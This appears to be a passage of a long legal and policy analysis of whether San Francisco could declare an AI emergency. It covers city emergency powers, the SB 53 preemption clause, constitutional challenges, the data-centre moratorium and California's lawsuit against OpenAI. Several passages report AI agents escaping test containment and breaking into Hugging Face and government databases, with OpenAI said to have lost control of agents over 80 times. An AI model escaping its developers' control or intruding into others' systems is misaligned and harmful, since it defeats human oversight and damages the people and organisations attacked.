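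That ruling helps the protesters, but the Los Angeles ordinance has numerical triggers. The mayor there can act, for example, when the homeless population is more than double the number of interim beds. San Francisco's Charter clause has nothing comparable for AI, so the mayor would be relying on general wording about lives and welfare. The supervisors could write an AI ordinance with triggers, such as a model reaching a defined level of dangerous capability, but they would have to agree on them.

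The other reservation is that frontier AI development may not be a municipal affair. Weingart called the ordinance a municipal affair because it governed the city's response to conditions exclusively within Los Angeles. A company could argue that frontier AI is different because it is developed in many places and would affect people everywhere. A Charter-only emergency might also leave the city without the mutual aid and legal immunities that come with the state act.

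### How judges review an emergency

San Francisco's police officers and firefighters went on strike in August 1975, demanding a 13.05 percent raise. The Board of Supervisors unanimously rejected a settlement on those terms. Mayor Joseph Alioto then declared an emergency and granted the raise anyway, and a taxpayer named Nick Verreos sued. The city's lawyers argued that judges could not second-guess the mayor's finding that an emergency existed.

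Rouse (1976) rejected that argument in *Verreos v. City and County of San Francisco*. The Charter gave the mayor these powers "in case of" an emergency, so an emergency had to actually exist, and a mayor's sincere but mistaken belief in one was not enough. The current clause opens with almost the same words, so the reasoning should still apply. Alioto still won, because Verreos's own complaint had described an almost complete loss of police and fire protection, which Rouse held was plainly an emergency.

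Perley took a more trusting approach in the Sonoma case. County employees there had staged unpredictable sickouts in July 1989, and on the worst day at the community hospital 118 of about 150 workers stayed away. The county supervisors passed an emergency ordinance that let managers put participants on unpaid leave. A trial judge found no emergency, but the Court of Appeal reversed. Perley wrote that judges owe "pronounced deference" to an emergency finding like the supervisors'. The facts recited in the ordinance count as evidence, and the challenger has to disprove the emergency.

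The two opinions are closer than they sound. Alioto had acted against the Board's wishes on the raise, whereas Sonoma's supervisors were unanimous, so a court might well give more weight to an AI emergency that San Francisco's Board had ratified. But ratification alone would not be enough. In 1975 the Board had also declared an emergency, and Rouse held that neither its declaration nor the mayor's sufficed without supporting facts. Because both disputes were about strikes, which could not have been local emergencies under section 8558, the opinions show how judges review emergency findings but are of little help in interpreting the state definition.

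A company could also argue that the danger from AI is too old to be an emergency. Rouse, drawing on an earlier San Francisco case, described an emergency as something unforeseen that calls for immediate action. In that case, the city's supervisors had cited the 1906 earthquake to exceed a tax limit in 1910, and the courts ruled against them, partly because they could have known about the conditions two years earlier. Researchers have been warning about AI for much longer than two years. The city could answer with the prison case, which the Governor won even though one officer described the overcrowding as chronic and no worse than it had been for months. It could add that agents breaking out of tests was a new development in 2026.

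A trial on these questions could be long. In a 1946 case about the San Francisco mayor's emergency powers, the judge heard evidence for two weeks. The companies' own incident reports, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's support for a slowdown would be some of the city's best evidence against them. Their lawyers could reply that someone can worry about the next decade without thinking that San Francisco is in extreme peril this month.

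### Which versions of the claim hold up

The broadest version of the claim is that frontier AI might kill everyone, so San Francisco is in extreme peril now. This probably fails the state test. A judge could accept the cause and the location, and might be persuaded about the peril, but the requirement for help from other cities and counties looks very hard to meet. The claim has a better chance under the Charter, especially if the Board agreed and the proclamation set out the evidence in detail. A court would still probably reject it, because the harm has no date and Hubinger, one of the most worried experts at the AI companies, rated current models low-risk.

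The protesters would have done better to make the narrower claim that companies based in the city had run agents they failed to contain, and that the next failure could reach systems San Franciscans depend on. The evidence for this was all public by September 17. The argument is respectable under the Charter, though the city would need to identify the systems at risk and explain how an agent could reach them. The remedy it suggests, a halt to dangerous tests until the companies can contain them, is also smaller than the one the marchers wanted.

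The general rise in AI-enabled attacks would have been weak support for a declaration in September, but much stronger support by early December. Such attacks are close to a cause listed in the legal definition, and the FBI's warning was about critical infrastructure. Officials would still have to explain why ordinary security work was not enough, given the British finding that it would stop nearly all such attacks.

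An attack that actually disabled essential city services would clearly qualify as an emergency under either definition. Whether the attacker used AI would hardly matter, since a human hacker who shut down the same systems would give the mayor the same grounds to declare one.

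## What would a declaration let the city do?

A valid local emergency mainly gives San Francisco faster control over its own staff, purchasing and suppliers. It also lets the city issue orders that bind the public, and it may trigger a state limit on prices and rents. It does not bring in outside money. The mayor needs someone else's agreement to use most of these powers for long.

| Power | Legal source | Who has to act |
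|---|---|---|
| Direct any department's staff and resources | City Charter, section 3.100(14); Administrative Code, section 7.6 | The mayor, with the Board's concurrence |
| Commandeer supplies at fair value | Administrative Code, section 7.6 | The mayor, with the Board's concurrence |
| Buy without competitive bidding | Administrative Code, section 21.15 | The city's purchaser or a department head; the Board approves larger department contracts |
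| Spend from reserves | City Charter, section 3.100(9) and its budget rules | The mayor proposes, the Board votes |
| Get help from other governments | Government Code, sections 8631 and 8632 | The city asks, the others agree |
| Issue orders to the public | Government Code, section 8634 | The Board, or the mayor as its designated official |
| Immunity from some damages claims | Government Code, section 8655 | Nobody: it applies automatically |
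| Recover response costs from the state | California Disaster Assistance Act | Usually the Governor, by proclaiming a state of emergency |
| Recover costs from the federal government | Stafford Act | The Governor asks, the President declares |

### Staff and supplies

Once a local emergency is in force, the mayor can require emergency work from any city employee, take staff or material from any department, and sign agreements with public agencies or private firms for special services (City and County of San Francisco, section 7.6). In an AI emergency, the mayor might lend the airport's network engineers to the Department of Emergency Management for a month.

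The mayor already has some of this flexibility. Under Proposition F, the mayor can move responsibilities between most departments unless the Board objects, according to the city's digest of the measure. The exceptions include the airport, the port and the transit agency, whose systems an attacker might well target. The emergency power would therefore add most to the mayor's authority over the exempt departments.

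Hiring new people would be harder because Section 7.6 doesn't suspend the civil-service rules. The mayor would probably have to waive them by separate order or use contractors.

The mayor can also buy vital supplies that the city lacks, or commandeer them if the need is immediate. These might be bottled water after an earthquake or spare servers during a cyberattack. The city has to pay fair value either way. The power covers things the city needs to use, so it would be an odd basis for taking a company's computers to switch them off.

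Section 7.6 lets the mayor command residents to help only in a state of emergency or a state of war emergency. The Charter's emergency clause, in GrowSF's copy, lets the mayor "command the aid of other persons" in any emergency. The Charter outranks the code, but a cautious city attorney would probably still wait for the Governor to proclaim a state of emergency. The difference could matter because many of the people who best understand frontier AI work for OpenAI and Anthropic. San Francisco could ask for their help or pay for it, but couldn't easily compel it.

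The Board keeps its own powers while the mayor runs the response. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst (2020) compared the city with others that have strong mayors. The executive branch directed most of the pandemic response in those cities too, but local legislatures could still pass urgency or emergency ordinances.

San Francisco's Board also has a quicker way to support a cooperative mayor. Under the Charter, ordinances that the mayor needs for emergency powers take effect immediately and are exempt from referendum. They still need two readings at least five days apart, but only six votes.

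### Buying in a hurry

San Francisco normally buys slowly. Many of its contracts take six to 12 months to complete, according to the findings in Proposition E, which GrowSF reproduces. In an emergency the city can skip competitive bidding under section 21.15, which the supervisors rewrote by a unanimous vote in July 2025. Mandelman sponsored the ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2025). It recognises an emergency in any of four situations:

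- a sudden, unforeseeable event requires immediate action to protect people, property or public health;
- the goods or services are scarce because of shortages in material or labour;
- an extraordinary condition, such as a flood or an act of terrorism, disrupts the city's operations;
- the mayor has formally declared an emergency under the Charter.

Only the last requires a declaration, and the mayor has to make it. If the supervisors proclaimed a local emergency themselves, departments might still have to show that one of the other three applied.

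An emergency contract is exempt from most of the city's rules for contractors, including those in its labour and environment codes. The buyer must still try to get three quotes. If the contract is above the normal threshold for competitive bidding, a department head who signs it directly must seek the Board's approval as soon as feasible. Each department must also send the Board a list of its emergency purchases every July.

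The same ordinance lets departments renegotiate or extend existing contracts in an emergency. During the pandemic, doing so required a mayoral order. Mayor Breed's *Forty-Seventh Supplement to Mayoral Proclamation Declaring the Existence of a Local Emergency* (2022), issued two years after the original proclamation, dealt only with contract extensions.

Proposition E may slow emergency contracting. It deletes a Charter section that let the city's purchasing director sign emergency contracts before the Controller, the city's chief financial officer, had certified that the money was available. The replacement text requires the certification and makes no exception for emergencies.

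### Money and help from outside

A declaration doesn't release the city's reserves. The mayor has to propose a supplemental appropriation, an addition to the budget, and the Board has to pass it, which they can do at any time. In *5 Things Mayor Daniel Lurie Could Do If He Were Actually Serious*, former supervisor Dean Preston urged them to fund rent relief this way. He also complained that nothing in Lurie's "rent emergency" package used emergency powers.

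Other cities and counties can lend staff and equipment under mutual-aid agreements, and state agencies can help too. If the Governor has not proclaimed a state of emergency, the state pays the extra costs of carrying out those agreements only when the Governor approves the costs, under section 8633 in Justia's copy of the law.

If only a local emergency is in force, the state's emergency office can help pay to repair damaged public property, provided its director agrees. State help with the cost of the response generally requires a proclamation by the Governor. If San Francisco declared an emergency over a danger that had not yet damaged anything, it would have no repairs to claim for.

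Federal money would be even harder to get. The President can declare a "major disaster" for a natural catastrophe, or for a fire, flood or explosion regardless of cause. An attack that damaged only computers would not clearly qualify. The President could instead declare an "emergency", a broader category, but federal aid is then normally limited to $5 million unless the President finds that more is needed.

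Section 8655 gives state and local governments immunity from damages claims over the judgement calls they make in carrying out the Emergency Services Act. If an official cut a clinic's connection to the city network to contain an attack, and a patient was harmed as a result, the city would have a defence. But the immunity would not make an unlawful order lawful or protect the city against a claim under federal civil-rights law.

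### Orders to the public

During a local emergency, the Board or an official it designates can issue orders "necessary to provide for the protection of life and property". The city must put the orders in writing and publicise them widely. The only example in Public.Law's *Government Code section 8634* is a curfew within set boundaries, and cities can still impose curfews under their ordinary powers.

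San Francisco's own laws give the mayor broader power than state law does. Section 7.6 allows rules "reasonably related" to protecting life and property, and the Charter allows whatever the mayor may "deem necessary". Someone challenging an order would argue that the state's stricter wording applies. The city could reply that it issued the order under the Charter, particularly if it had also declared the emergency under the Charter.

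Suppose AI-enabled attacks had begun to shut down hospital computers. An order requiring every hospital in San Francisco to report an attack to the city within an hour would have a good chance of being upheld as "necessary", because ambulance dispatchers need to know which emergency rooms are working. An order that every business in the city stop using AI agents would be much harder to defend, because a judge who knew of the British finding about good security practice could ask why the city had not tried something narrower. An order aimed at AI companies would face further obstacles in state and federal law.

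Disobeying a lawful emergency order is a misdemeanour under section 8665 of the Government Code, punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

### The limit on prices and rents

A local declaration can trigger Section 396 of the Penal Code, the state's law against price gouging, without any further order from the city. In FindLaw's copy, current to January 2026, the law makes it a crime to raise the price of many essentials by more than 10 percent after the President, the Governor or an authorised local official declares an emergency. These essentials include food, fuel, medical supplies, building materials, hotel rooms and rental housing. Sellers have a defence if they can prove that their own costs rose. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $10,000 fine.

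Most of the limits last 30 days, but those on repair and clean-up services last 180. Local officials can extend them by up to 30 days at a time. According to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*, the protections do not last longer just because the emergency continues. The rule on rents also covers "any period" for which officials extend the declaration. It is less clear how this applies in San Francisco, where a local emergency stays in force until someone ends it. Supervisors who wanted the limits to last longer would be wise to vote expressly to extend them.

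The 30 days run from the declaration, and section 396 does not mention ratification. Read literally, the section could keep the limit in force even if the emergency lapsed after a week because the Board never voted to ratify it.

The effect on rents could be large. If an apartment outside rent control last rented for $4,000 a month and its market rent had risen by 26 percent, in line with the city's median, the landlord could ask a new tenant for $5,040. Section 396 would cap the rent at $4,400. The limit is looser for a rent-controlled apartment that falls vacant during the emergency, because the landlord can start from the last tenant's rent or 160 percent of the federal government's "fair market rent", whichever is higher, and then add 10 percent.

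As Preston pointed out, state law usually stops San Francisco from limiting the rent when a new tenant moves in. Section 396 is also a state law, so it can temporarily limit that rent. Until now it has covered only leases with an initial term of a year or less. A bill by state senator Ben Allen, which the Governor signed on September 30, 2026, removes that restriction. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026), most California bills take effect the following January.

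### Would an AI declaration trigger the limit?

A declaration about the dangers of AI might unintentionally hold down rents that the growth of AI companies had pushed up.

The declaration the marchers wanted probably wouldn't trigger Penal Code section 396, the state's price-gouging law. California's general test for an emergency accepts "extreme peril", but section 396 requires an emergency "resulting from" an earthquake, fire, epidemic or similar event, or from some "other natural or manmade disaster". AI is manmade, but an emergency can't have resulted from a disaster that might happen later.

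Tenants could reasonably reply that the legislature asked courts to read section 396 liberally, and that the Attorney General's guidance describes the protections as starting immediately after a declaration, with no separate inquiry into whether a disaster has occurred. A landlord facing jail would answer that the definition is part of the crime. The landlord's argument seems stronger, especially because the legislature's stated concern in the section is declared emergencies that disrupt the market, and fear of a future AI model would not cause a shortage of apartments.

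If an attack cut off the city's power or water, the limit would almost certainly apply, because that would be a manmade disaster on any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether the limit would apply to a preventive declaration after a run of smaller attacks, and landlords might spend the whole 30 days not knowing whether they were breaking the law.

The Board could avoid the uncertainty for food, fuel and other goods by passing its own price-gouging ordinance with a clear trigger, which section 396 allows.

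### A modest AI declaration

Suppose in December 2026, after the FBI's warning about attacks on critical infrastructure, Lurie proclaims a local emergency over AI-enabled attacks on the systems San Francisco depends on. The proclamation names the systems at risk and cites the evidence, and the Board ratifies it. The proclamation orders four measures, none of which would slow the development of a frontier model.

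| Measure | Could the city do it already? | What the declaration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the Department of Emergency Management | Yes | Power to take staff from any department |
| Audit city networks for weaknesses | Yes | Some urgency |
| Sign emergency contracts for security work | Only in some cases | Preventive work without bidding |
| Publish a report on the threat | Yes | A natural deadline |

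Lurie does not need a declaration to tell the department to open its operations centre. Section 7.6 lists control of the city's emergency services among the mayor's standing powers, separately from those that begin with a proclamation. He could also convene the San Francisco Disaster Council, which advises the mayor on emergency planning.

**The audit.** Proposition E puts the City Administrator, whom the mayor appoints, in charge of the city's information technology, including security standards that affect more than one department. The administrator can demand special reports from departments, and the measure extends this authority to the airport, the transit agency and the public utilities. The city could therefore audit the water system and the buses without declaring an emergency.

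A declaration would help most with **contracts**. Without one, a department would have to fit preventive security work into one of the other three situations in section 21.15. An attack would be hard to call unforeseeable after the FBI had warned of it, and the city's operations would not yet have been disrupted. A shortage of security specialists might qualify, if the department could show one. Departments can also add closely related work to an existing contract, but only if they already have a suitable supplier. A declaration would remove these difficulties and could save months.

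Contracting without bidding would be faster, but San Francisco might overpay, and section 396 does not expressly limit prices for security consulting. Auditors would also need access to sensitive records. The city's rules on private information, chapter 12M of the Administrative Code, still apply to emergency contracts.

Any department can publish a report without a declaration, and supervisors can already question Mayor Lurie in person at the monthly Board meeting the Charter requires him to attend. A declaration would add the Board's 60-day review, and Lurie could promise the report in time for that vote. The report should give the number of attacks, the cost of the response and the conditions for ending the emergency, but leave out any weakness the city hasn't fixed yet.

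A declaration would speed up contracting, but the city could also do that by amending section 21.15 to cover a credible warning of a cyberattack. Supervisors could once propose such a change, but under Proposition E, only the City Administrator can introduce most purchasing ordinances, and the Board can approve or reject them but not amend them.

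## Could the city use it to stop work at OpenAI and Anthropic?

To give the marchers what they wanted, Lurie would have to add a fifth measure, an order to the companies. Suppose it reads, "No company may train a frontier model from offices in San Francisco for 60 days." Suppose also that the Board ratifies the emergency and accepts the order, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then ask a judge to block it.

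The companies would very probably win in court, and quickly. California passed a law in 2025 that bars cities from regulating this subject, and a judge can apply it without deciding how dangerous AI is. Most of the federal objections are weaker. Even if the city overcame every objection, the companies could keep training models by moving some of their staff across the bay.

### The state's ban on local rules

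Article XI, section 7 of the state constitution, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*, gives California cities their general power to make rules. A city can enforce its rules only "within its limits", and they must be "not in conflict with general laws", meaning the laws of the state.

The Supreme Court of California applied the second limit in *O'Connell v. City of Stockton* (2007), when it ruled against Stockton in a dispute over the city's seizure of cars used to buy drugs or solicit prostitutes. A local law conflicts with state law, and is therefore void, if it duplicates state law, contradicts it or enters an area that the state has fully occupied.

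Judges often have to infer whether the state meant to occupy an area. With frontier AI they don't, because SB 53 has an express preemption clause. In Plural Policy's copy of the official digest, the clause covers a local measure with these features:

- it is a "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law";
- a "city, county, city and county, municipality, or local agency" adopted it;
- the adoption was on or after January 1, 2025;
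- it is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in "their management of catastrophic risk".

This wording dates from 2025, so a city lawyer would still need to check for 2026 amendments. San Francisco is the only combined city and county in California, so the city can't argue that the Legislature overlooked it. The cut-off date is about nine months before Newsom signed the bill, so it also applies to any rule a city rushed through while the Legislature was debating.

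**An emergency order is almost certainly a "rule" or "regulation".** Section 8634, the state provision on emergency orders, refers to "orders and regulations", and section 7.6 of the city's code lets the mayor make rules. San Francisco could argue that a mayor issues an order and only a legislature adopts a law, but the Board's vote to accept the order would weaken that argument. The city could also argue that the relevant law is the Charter's emergency clause, which is much older than 2025, but a judge would probably look at when the city imposed the ban rather than when it gained the power to do so.

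The city has a better argument based on the word "management." SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The city could say that an order to stop training does not tell a company how to manage a risk, because it removes the activity that creates the risk. But then a city could shut down a whole laboratory even though it could not require a safety test. It is hard to believe that a legislature that wanted one set of rules for the state intended that.

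The proclamation would weaken the city's position. To justify the emergency, Lurie would have to state in it that frontier AI might kill a great many people, and the companies would cite that statement to show that the order is about catastrophic risk.

An emergency order would have a fair chance of staying outside the clause if it addressed a danger smaller than a catastrophic risk and applied to every company rather than only frontier developers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A smaller danger can still be a local emergency. For example, an AI agent that shut down the city's emergency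 call centre for an afternoon might kill ten people.

| What the city might restrict | Would SB 53 block it? | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models from city offices | Almost certainly | A short delay at most |
| Any company's tests of AI agents that could break into systems in the city | Perhaps not | Some tests would stop or move |
| Silence by any business whose software breaks into a city system | Probably not | None |
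| New data centres, because of their power use, noise and pollution | No | Almost none |

The city could also invoke home rule. A city with its own charter governs its municipal affairs but must follow state law on everything else, according to the California State Treasurer's Office's *Charter City Powers*. San Francisco would have difficulty arguing that frontier AI development is a municipal affair. SCOCAblog's *municipal taxes are almost always municipal affairs* counted 20 recent California Supreme Court decisions on municipal affairs, of which the state won 12. All eight of the cities' wins were about taxes or wages. Los Angeles kept its housing emergency in the *Fix the City* case, but the Legislature had not forbidden cities to declare one.

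The protesters can reasonably complain that the state stopped cities from regulating the danger and did little to regulate it itself. An analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. But a legislature is allowed to do that, and only the Legislature can undo it. In a state of emergency, the Governor can suspend regulatory statutes, which no California mayor can do.

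### Federal preemption

Congress had not overridden local AI rules by mid-November 2026. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that a comprehensive AI bill backed by OpenAI, Anthropic and others was still before Congress.

Any such law could settle the San Francisco case by itself. In June, House members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the targets as state laws related to AI development, the same activity the 60-day order would restrict. Federal laws that preempt state laws normally preempt city laws too.

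Earlier attempts in Congress to ban state AI regulation had failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt, in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) reported in October that the White House still wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and that a court fight over Colorado's law was under way. Preempting a local law takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, so a president's objection is not enough. But the executive order makes it likely that federal lawyers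 would support the companies in a court case against San Francisco.

### Commerce, property and fair notice

The companies would add several constitutional claims. None is as good as the state-law claim, though a couple could cause the city real trouble.

Courts do not let states and cities discriminate against **interstate commerce** or burden it too heavily. The order does not discriminate, since it treats a Texan company with an office on Market Street the same as OpenAI. A large effect in other states would not be enough to invalidate it either. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The companies would have a stronger argument under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which courts use to strike down laws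 whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds their local benefit. San Franciscans would get very little benefit if training carried on somewhere else.

A **takings** claim, which would argue that the city had in effect taken property and must pay for it, also looks weak. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. Judges weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations, and the kind of action the government took. Sixty days is short, and a company could use its idle training computers to run existing models for customers. But the sums might still frighten a city attorney. If a company paid $10 billion a year for computers it could use only for training, 60 lost days would cost it about $1.6 billion, roughly a tenth of San Francisco's annual budget.

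**Due process** would not require a hearing for each company before a general rule took effect. Even when a city acts against one business, it can sometimes hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court allowed Chicago to do that in 1908, when inspectors wanted to destroy poultry they thought was rotten. Vagueness is the more serious problem, because disobeying the order would be a crime. The order would need to make clear, for example, whether an engineer "trains" a model by looking at a chart of its progress, and whether a small update to a finished model counts. The city could address this with careful definitions. The obvious choice is SB 53's, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but using it would make the order look even more like a rule about frontier developers.

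### Is training a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment claim is harder to predict. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California held that the source code of an encryption program was protected expression. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* that code is speech, but that the government has more room to regulate what the code does when it runs.

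Training seems closer to the second half of that sentence. Computers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs better, and nobody publishes or reads anything. The companies would reply that they choose the material a model learns from and shape how it answers, much as an editor would. They would add that banning the training also bans everything the model might later have produced.

San Francisco's best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), where the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The closure also stopped book sales, but the state was targeting the prostitution. The city could argue that it was targeting dangerous capabilities, not a model's opinions.

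That would probably persuade a judge not to apply the strictest test. The order could still fail a milder one, under which the city would have to show that the order serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on all frontier training is broad, and it would serve its purpose badly because the companies could escape it by moving. A judge who had already struck down the order under SB 53 would not need to decide any of this.

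### What the pandemic cases add

San Francisco's lawyers would rely heavily on the COVID-19 closures. Governments shut gyms, restaurants and shops for months, on uncertain evidence and at enormous cost, and courts mostly let them. Many judges relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Supreme Court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination.

The most useful case for the city came from Los Angeles County, which banned outdoor dining in November 2020. Restaurants sued, and a trial judge ruled that the county should have weighed the economic harm against the benefits. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in March 2021 because the county had a rational basis for expecting the ban to slow the virus. The court did not think judges should weigh the harm and benefits themselves. Another California appeals court rejected takings claims by San Diego restaurants and gyms in *640 Tenth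 v. Newsom* (2022).

The courts' deference to pandemic orders had limits. In May 2020 the US Supreme Court refused to block California's restrictions on church services, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that elected officials need broad latitude when the science is uncertain. By April 2021, in *Tandon v. Newsom*, a majority blocked the state's limits on worship at home. Businesses without a religious claim fared much worse, which would hurt an AI company's case unless a judge accepted that training is speech.

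The pandemic cases are a good answer to the takings claim and to any complaint that the order is unreasonable, and they would also help in a dispute over how much evidence the city needs. They don't help with SB 53, because in 2020 state law gave local health officers the power to close businesses and the judges were deciding whether officials had used it sensibly, whereas state law takes that power away for frontier AI.

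The pandemic also showed what can happen when a company defies a local order to close. Alameda County's health order kept Tesla's Fremont factory shut in the spring of 2020. Tesla sued on May 9, and two days later Elon Musk announced that he was restarting production against the county's rules and asked that he be the only person arrested if the police arrested anyone. The county probably had the law on its side throughout, but the police arrested nobody, and the county agreed to a reopening plan within days. Tesla dropped its suit, and in 2021 it moved its headquarters to Texas.

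### The computers are somewhere else

Most of what the city would need to control is outside its borders, where it has no power. OpenAI has trained models at a very large site in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic has used Amazon's data centres in Indiana. The people who design the models and start and monitor the training runs work in the companies' San Francisco offices.

The people in those offices are important, but they can work elsewhere. If OpenAI told its training team to work from home, an order that covers only offices would not apply to them. The city could extend the order to anyone in San Francisco, but inspectors would then have to find out what people were working on at home. Engineers working from home in Oakland would be beyond the city's reach either way, and both companies have offices in other cities.

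The order might barely affect a training run that had already started, because the computers in Texas would keep running and someone in Seattle could monitor the charts. It would disrupt work most in the weeks before a run, when a team is debating the design and wants to meet in person. At a guess, the companies would perhaps lose a week or two of work out of the 60 days. Losing all 60 seems very unlikely.

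The penalty would put little pressure on either company because the fine is negligible for them, although the threat of jail might worry an individual manager. To enforce the order effectively, the city would have to ask a judge for an injunction, and the judge would then have to address SB 53.

### Zoning and the waterfront data centre

San Francisco has already paused one part of the AI industry, new data centers, without declaring a local emergency. *San Francisco supervisors seek 45-day pause on new data centers* (Agcaoili, 2026) described the proposal two days before the march. The supervisors passed it unanimously on October 6 (Hughes, 2026, *San Francisco passes temporary moratorium on data centers as permanent rules eyed*). On November 17 they voted unanimously to extend it by 10 months and 15 days (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Extends Data Center Moratorium, Citing Gaps in Environmental Impact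 Report*).

Those odd periods match the ones in section 65858 of the Government Code, which lets a city freeze a type of land use while it writes permanent rules. The freeze needs a four-fifths vote, which is nine supervisors, and a finding of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The city can extend it once more, for a year.

The freeze is holding up a data centre proposed for the waterfront in September. *東灣房產公司 擬金山建數據中心* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), named the developer as Nestory Park Capital, an East Bay property company, and the site as private industrial land at 1215 Michigan Street. The site is in Dogpatch, a short way south of OpenAI's offices. Supervisor Connie Chan, who was running for Congress against Scott Wiener, opposed the project at once, as Redmond (2026) noted with approval in *AI operators aren't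 slowing down*.

The supervisors' stated reasons were local. As Maxwell reported, the Planning Department had found large gaps in what the city knows about its existing data centres, including how much water and electricity they use. The department warned that a 50-megawatt facility could draw as much power as 25,000 new homes from a grid already near its limit. Rudy Gonzalez, the head of the building trades council, opposed a permanent ban and asked the city to treat small research sites differently from big commercial ones.

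Reasons like these keep the moratorium outside the scope of SB 53. If supervisors defended it as a way to slow down dangerous AI, a developer could argue that it was really a rule about catastrophic risk.

Holding up data centre expansions in the city wouldn't slow down dangerous AI. The largest expansion on hold, at 400 Paul Avenue in the Bayview, would have taken a data centre from nine megawatts to 36, while OpenAI's site in Abilene was planned for about 1,200. Zoning wouldn't stop work at the companies' offices either, because they occupy buildings where office work is already legal. A new zoning rule against "frontier AI laboratories" would again fall under the preemption clause.

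### Taxes and purchasing

Taxes are a city's safest option legally, according to SCOCAblog. San Francisco already taxes businesses on their gross receipts and could ask voters to approve a higher rate for AI companies. The money could pay for rent relief or better city cybersecurity. The tax would not stop training, and the companies would leave long before the rate was high enough to do so. The city also couldn't tax the computers in Texas.

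Article XIII C of the state constitution normally requires a city to hold the vote on a general tax at a regular election for its governing body, and San Francisco's next one is in 2028. The exception is an emergency that the governing body declares unanimously. If all eleven supervisors voted to declare one, they could put an AI tax on the ballot earlier, without the mayor's proclamation.

The city has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In July 2025 it gave about 30,000 employees access to Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models. It could require the supplier of any such tool to report security incidents promptly or let an outside expert test it. Courts usually accept conditions that concern the product being bought, but they become suspicious when a government uses its contracts to punish conduct elsewhere. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing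 to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. A refusal to buy from any company that trains frontier models would face the same legal problem. The city also buys too little to make either company change course.

### Taking the companies to court

A lawsuit is the city's most promising tool, because SB 53 preempts laws that a city adopts, and suing under state law doesn't involve adopting one. San Francisco's City Attorney can sue over a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or comfort. The office can also sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It can't enforce SB 53 itself, because only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under it.

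The office has used these laws against much larger opponents than a landlord. It won a nuisance ruling against Walgreens over opioids in 2022, and the company settled for $230 million the next year. In 2024 the office sued the operators of websites that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, brought such a case against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He sued in San Francisco Superior Court over the July break-in at Hugging Face, on both of these grounds. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of removing safeguards from experimental models and then testing them in a flawed environment, although it knew the models were dangerous. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint also describes an intrusion into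 foreign government databases that hold health information. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Boone reported for the Associated Press that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

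Bonta's suit avoids most of the problems the 60-day order would face. He relies on old state laws, so preemption by SB 53 and the limits of a city's power aren't at issue. He has to prove that OpenAI did something wrong, but not that San Francisco is in extreme peril. An injunction would also bind the company itself, so if a judge ordered OpenAI to stop testing hacking agents on a network that can reach the internet, it couldn't avoid the order by sending its engineers to Oakland.

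But the suit is slower and narrower. Even collecting evidence has been a struggle. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts and heavily redacted messages. Anthropic is not a defendant, and Bonta is not trying to end frontier development, which he says in his complaint has great potential for science and the economy if companies do it safely. A city attorney could bring a similar case, perhaps over an attack on San Francisco's own systems, but a second suit about the Hugging Face break-in would add little, and a judge might well put it on hold until the state's suit was over.

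## What did the city's earlier emergency declarations do?

A lawsuit like Bonta's can take years, and the marchers wanted San Francisco to act as quickly as it does in an emergency. Since 2019, the city's leaders have used the word "emergency" for a virus, a neighbourhood, a drug, the rent, the weather and the climate. Only three of the six cases below were local emergencies in the legal sense.

| Subject | Date | Legal form | Board vote | Rules or powers it changed | Result |
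|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | April 2, 2019 | Resolution | Unanimous | None | A technical report, then a plan and binding targets |
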